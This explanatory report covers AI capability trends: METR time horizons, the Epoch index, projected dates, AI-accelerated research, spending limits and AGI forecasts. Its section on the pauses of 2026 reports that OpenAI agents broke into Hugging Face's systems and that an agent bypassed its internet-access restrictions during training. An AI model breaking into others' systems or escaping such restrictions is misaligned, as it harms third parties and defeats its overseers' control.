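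At a model's 50% time horizon, its success rate on individual tasks can be far from 50%. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake. The correction lowered recent models' values by up to 20%, according to its post *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The first four values below come from the table that METR (2026) published in January, before the correction. The last two date from after it, and Anthropic cites them in *When AI builds itself* (2026).

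| Model | 50% time horizon | Before or after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | Before |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 60 minutes | Before |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 214 minutes | Before |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 320 minutes | Before |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 12 hours | After |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (evaluated March 2026) | At least 16 hours | After |

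The 2025 paper found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. METR's January table, before the correction, gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. Later estimates are longer. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated 4.2 months in May 2026, using the 80% time horizon, and Anthropic estimates roughly four months.

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so "at least 16 hours" is not a precise value. In August its page still had no time horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. METR published its next large set of results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, where Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded that abilities useful in AI research were improving fast and getting harder to measure.

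### How Epoch combines benchmarks

A benchmark stops being useful once the best models score close to 100%, so no single one can track progress for long. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, 41 as of June 2026 according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It can compare an old model with the latest one even if they have no benchmark in common, as long as a model released between them was tested on one benchmark with the old model and a harder one with the latest.

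Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score it expects a model to get on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes as capability moves above or below that point. ARC-AGI has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, so a model at 140 should score 25% and one at 150 should score 72%. WeirdML has the same difficulty but a slope of 0.08, so the same two models should score 39% and 59%.

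Epoch's software finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the scores. It does not use release dates or computing power. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The index relies on the tendency of scores on different tests to rise together. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, and 0.68 for benchmarks from different categories.

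The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason before answering. In Epoch's September 2026 data, it rose from 136.6 for o1-mini to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5, released in June. Epoch's page on GPT-6 Astra later listed a score of 167. By 17 November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the index, according to Epoch's *Our latest work*. Epoch had changed its statistical method two weeks earlier, so scores from before and after the change may not be exactly comparable.

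Epoch AI observes that when it launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still holds, 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months. This somewhat supports a doubling time of about four months, though Epoch doesn't claim the correspondence is permanent.

### A projection from 16 hours

Suppose the time horizon was exactly 16 hours in March 2026. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 10.4 times as long, or 3.4 doublings. A working year of 2,000 hours is 125 times as long, or 7 doublings.

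| 50% time horizon | Doublings from 16 hours | If it doubles every 4 months | If it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 3.4 | 14 months (May 2027) | 24 months (March 2028) |
| One working year | 7 | 28 months (July 2028) | 49 months (April 2030) |

The calculation assumes that growth stays exponential at a constant rate for up to four more years. It also assumes that month-long tasks resemble METR's current ones, which are self-contained and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. The human times come from people new to the task, so an employee who already knows the project would often finish a "month-long" task in less than a month.

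The starting point may be too low. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours and an index score of 155. GPT-6 Astra scored 12 points higher. If every five points corresponds to a doubling of the time horizon, its horizon would be about 60 hours in September 2026. With a doubling every four months, the time horizon would then reach a working month around February 2027 instead of May. But this estimate extends a rough correspondence between index scores and time horizons well beyond the range where METR trusts its own measurements.

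Even if the projection is right, a model that succeeds at only half of these long tasks would not be general AI. Nearly all the tasks would involve computers, and the model might not be able to learn an unfamiliar job or run a laboratory. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other kinds of task, such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons. METR expects time horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If a field's time horizon is a hundredth of software's and grows at the same rate, the field will reach each target 27 months after software at the faster rate and 47 months after at the slower one.

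### How well the trend has held up

One reason to take the trend seriously is that it held up when METR changed its measurement method. In January 2026, METR introduced a larger set of tasks and new testing software, and re-estimated the values for 14 of its 33 earlier models. Most of the new values were within the old margins of error.

Some of METR's estimates did change, such as GPT-5's, which rose from 137 minutes on the old tasks to 214 on the new ones. That is only 0.64 of a doubling, or two and a half months of progress at the faster rate. The March correction was at most a third of a doubling. Errors of this size hardly affect a projection of several years. An error in the doubling time matters far more because it applies to every doubling.

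The doubling time has also changed before. Epoch AI finds that the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, and that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. Adding 8 points a year to GPT-4's score of 126 in March 2023 gives about 154 for September 2026, but the actual figure was 167. The early data are very uncertain, but the example shows that extrapolation can underestimate progress. Developers found a better way to train models, which no one could have predicted from the earlier data.

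A common objection is that an exponential curve and the early part of an S-shaped one look alike. In the standard S-curve, growth slows as the level approaches a ceiling:

growth rate = initial growth rate × (1 − level ÷ ceiling)

If time horizons had a ceiling of 160 hours, growth would have slowed by only 10% when they reached 16 hours, lengthening a four-month doubling time to 4.4 months. Nobody could detect that slowdown in METR's data, yet models would never reach a time horizon of one working month.

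METR does not fit an S-curve because it has seen no sign of slowing, and without one, tiny differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. This is a good reason not to publish an estimate, but it doesn't show that there is no ceiling. When GPT-4's time horizon was 3.5 minutes, one could also have objected that growth might level off, and a ceiling of 35 minutes would have fitted the data equally well. Time horizons have since doubled about eight times. The possibility of a ceiling is useful for forecasting only if there is a reason to expect it at a particular level.

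### Does AI now speed up AI research?

Some people expect the trend to continue or steepen because AI now helps build AI. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Both figures are Anthropic's claims about its own product, and its own models made the ratings behind the 26%.

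Neither figure measures how much faster research has become. If coding takes 40% of researchers' time (an invented share) and AI makes it instantaneous, the other 60% still takes as long as before. Research then goes 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7, times as fast. By the same calculation, if the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time, research would be about 1.35 times as fast.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports an outside estimate from METR that AI speeds up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially up to three. It is reasonable for this estimate to be higher than 1.35, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead.

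If better methods arrived 1.9 times as fast while spending on computation stayed on the same path, total progress, measured in doublings, would be about 1.4 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because only part of the progress comes from better methods. On the estimates already discussed, the computation used in training grows 3.6-fold a year, and better methods make it 3.0 times as useful each year. A four-month doubling time would then fall to 2.8 months. The four-month figure probably already includes some of this effect, since Claude was writing code throughout the period the estimate is based on.

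Progress will keep accelerating only if research speeds up faster than new improvements get harder to find. Suppose each doubling of capability makes research 20% faster, but the next doubling takes 30% more research. Each doubling then takes 1.3 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.08, times as long as the last, so progress slows even though AI is helping more. If each doubling made research 40% faster, the ratio would be about 0.93 and progress would keep accelerating. These numbers are invented, but they show why a modest change in how much AI helps could have a large effect over several years.

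Cunningham and colleagues (September 2026) find that such feedback loops are not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration. Epoch's index fits this conclusion. Ho and colleagues proposed using their method to detect a sudden acceleration from automated research, and the best scores since September 2024 have so far stayed close to a straight line. AI assistance may still be helping to keep that line straight by offsetting the growing difficulty of finding improvements. The loops are therefore a better argument that the present pace will last than that it will soon increase. However, Cunningham and colleagues' finding could soon be out of date if the share of work that Claude leads keeps growing as it did in 2026.

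### Easy scoring and unreliable work

Both METR's tasks and Epoch's benchmarks favour work that a computer can mark, which is also the easiest kind to train models on. The measures may therefore track the abilities that are improving fastest.

Recent announcements have the same bias. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the new model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. This is very impressive, but a computer can check every line of a formal proof, and there is no such check on how well someone manages a research group.

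METR accepts much of this objection. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and they scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests did. Epoch AI makes a similar point about RE-Bench, whose machine-learning tasks give quick feedback and have little going on in parallel, unlike research on software with millions of lines of code.

In the most direct recent test, in November, Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its staff's work. None met its standard for an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which led Epoch's index. But a pass-or-fail result doesn't show how quickly models are approaching the standard. They could fail for years and then pass within months of one another, as happened on several of the puzzle benchmarks. Repeating the test every few months would be more informative than the first result.

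Reliability is a separate problem, because a model that can do a task may not do it every time. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that, in a test on real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. Its average accuracy on a single attempt must therefore have been at least 62.5%, and at most about 91% if the attempts were independent. With this reliability, a user would have to check every answer for many office tasks.

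METR's headline figures use a 50% success rate, which few employers would accept. The invented model from earlier, with a 50% time horizon of one hour, would have a 99% time horizon of about 17 seconds if the same curve held at that success rate. METR doesn't report 99% time horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

Requiring higher reliability does not necessarily change the rate of progress. METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80% reliability and expects the same at higher levels. If so, a stricter standard delays each date by a fixed amount. In the invented example, the 80% time horizon is a fifth of the 50% one, so it reaches a working month 2.3 doublings later, which is 9 months at the faster rate and 16 at the slower. The 99% time horizon reaches it almost eight doublings later, or 31 and 54 months. This is a long delay for work where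 mistakes can do serious harm, such as medicine.

Longer time horizons may mostly reflect better reliability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Suppose a task consists of steps that must all succeed. A model with a 99% chance of success at each step has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and raising the rate to 99.5% extends that to 138. Halving the error rate doubles the length of task the model can complete, so a steady exponential trend could come from the error rate halving every few months. If so, the model's remaining errors are worth watching, especially those it can't detect by itself.

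### Money, chips and power

The strongest reason to expect a slowdown is that AI companies have to pay for growth in computation. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

At that rate, Anthropic would spend $160 billion a year by late 2027 and $640 billion by late 2028. For comparison, Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, up 77% from the year before. By 2031, Anthropic's computing spending would exceed the current US GDP. Fourfold annual growth must therefore end within about five years, and probably much sooner.

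Chips are a limit too. In the same set of findings, Epoch reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. Training runs that grow 3.6-fold every year take up an increasing share of that capacity, which can't go on indefinitely. But supply is growing fast. The chip company Broadcom doubled the computing power of its shipments of TPUs, a kind of AI chip, between the second and third quarters of 2026. Electricity is harder to add quickly. Epoch's September 2026 ranking put the largest operational AI data centre, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor.

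In a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch AI extended the trends in computation, power and data to 2030 and judged that each potential bottleneck could probably be overcome. Google has an interest in this conclusion, but it suggests that physical limits may not stop the trend before 2030, provided that investment keeps growing exponentially.

A shortage of money is more likely to affect the slower projection than the faster one. If models' time horizon doubles every four months, it will reach a working year in July 2028, when Anthropic's spending could plausibly still be on its present path. If it doubles every seven months, it will reach a working year in 2030, and by then the growth in spending will probably have slowed.

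### What a fall in investment would do now

Speech recognition improved during the second AI winter partly because DARPA kept paying for it. Progress in today's models would be more vulnerable to a general loss of funding than most AI research was then. By Moravec's account, a typical AI program ran on about the same computing power for thirty years, whatever the field's budget, whereas roughly half of the measured progress today comes from larger training runs.

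A rough estimate of how much a fall in investment might matter can start from three assumptions. The first is that a four-month doubling time requires effective computation to keep growing elevenfold a year, as it has recently. The second is that slower growth lengthens the doubling time in proportion. The third is that each dollar buys 1.35 times as much computation as it did the year before, which is the long-run rate and makes computing ten times cheaper every 7.7 years.

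| One year of | More computation × better methods | Doubling time during that year |
|---|---|---|
| The recent trend | 3.6 × 3.0 = 10.8 | 4 months |
| Constant spending | 1.35 × 3.0 = 4.1 | 7 months |
| Half the spending | 0.68 × 3.0 = 2.0 | 14 months |
| Half the spending, with methods improving half as fast | 0.68 × 1.7 = 1.2 | 5 years |

If spending stopped growing, progress would continue at about the seven-month rate, because chips and methods would keep improving. Halving spending would be much more serious, but only for about a year if spending then held steady. The last row shows the dangerous case, because researchers need computers to test new methods, and companies that lose half their funding may also lay off researchers.

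The estimate for better methods is the weakest part of the table. If the true figure is near the bottom of Ho and colleagues' range, where methods don't improve, halving investment would stop progress immediately.

If investment collapsed, the existing chips would remain. Their owners might sell computing time cheaply, and developers could use more of it for training and less for serving customers. A collapse would therefore probably slow progress for some years without returning it to an earlier level.

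### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 developers also slowed down deliberately for non-financial reasons. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused some of its training for two weeks in August, after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic reported pausing some of its riskier training environments for several weeks.

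In September an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on its internet access during training. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI then said it would pause the remaining training and tool use of its most capable models. Reuters reported that it had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. But OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than eight weeks after the pause became public.

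So far the pauses have been too short to affect the trend much. A two-week halt delays progress by at most two weeks, or an eighth of a doubling at the faster rate. GPT-6 Astra's index score in September was slightly above the straight line, but that isn't strong evidence that the pauses had little effect, because much of the model's training probably came before them.

A lasting agreement to slow down would change the forecast dates. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the industry to coordinate its pace, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that this was necessary. If all the leading developers slowed from a doubling every four months to one every eight, a working year would be 56 months away instead of 28. Such a slowdown would not be evidence that the technology had reached its limits, so anyone who sees the curve flatten in 2027 will need to find out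 whether developers chose to slow down.

### What forecasters expect

The published forecasts for general AI range from 2028 to the middle of the century:

| Forecaster | Median date | What must exist by then |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | August 2028 | One system that passes a conversation test, does well on two written tests and learns an old video game |
| Eli Lifland, AI Futures Project | About 2031 | AGI |
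| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | October 2032 | One system that passes a harder conversation test, does well on knowledge and programming tests and can direct a robot to assemble a model car |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | 2047, if before 2100 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 2050, if before 2100 | The same |

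The Metaculus dates come from its question list in July 2026, when about 1,800 people had answered the first question and 1,900 the second. The institute surveyed its panel in April and May. Lifland's date is older. Epoch AI gives it as his median at the time of a post comparing his views with those of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize. The AI Futures Project has since estimated, in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, that time horizons double every 4 to 4.5 months.

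The four-year gap between the two Metaculus dates comes entirely from the definitions, since both questions appeared on the same site. Robots may account for much of the gap. The institute's definition doesn't require a robot, but it covers every mainly non-physical occupation, including those where results take years to judge or where few records exist for a model to learn from. One occupation that is hard to automate could therefore delay the date by decades.

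The institute's dates also apply only if AGI arrives this century. The median panelist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Combining this with the experts' median date of 2050 gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by then, rather than the 50% that the date alone suggests.

A time horizon of a working year in software would not be enough for a model to meet any of these definitions. Lifland would probably take it as a sign that AGI was close. Erdil, who has argued publicly that AGI is several decades away, might accept the measurement and keep his forecast, because he doubts that benchmarks are a good guide to how near AGI is.
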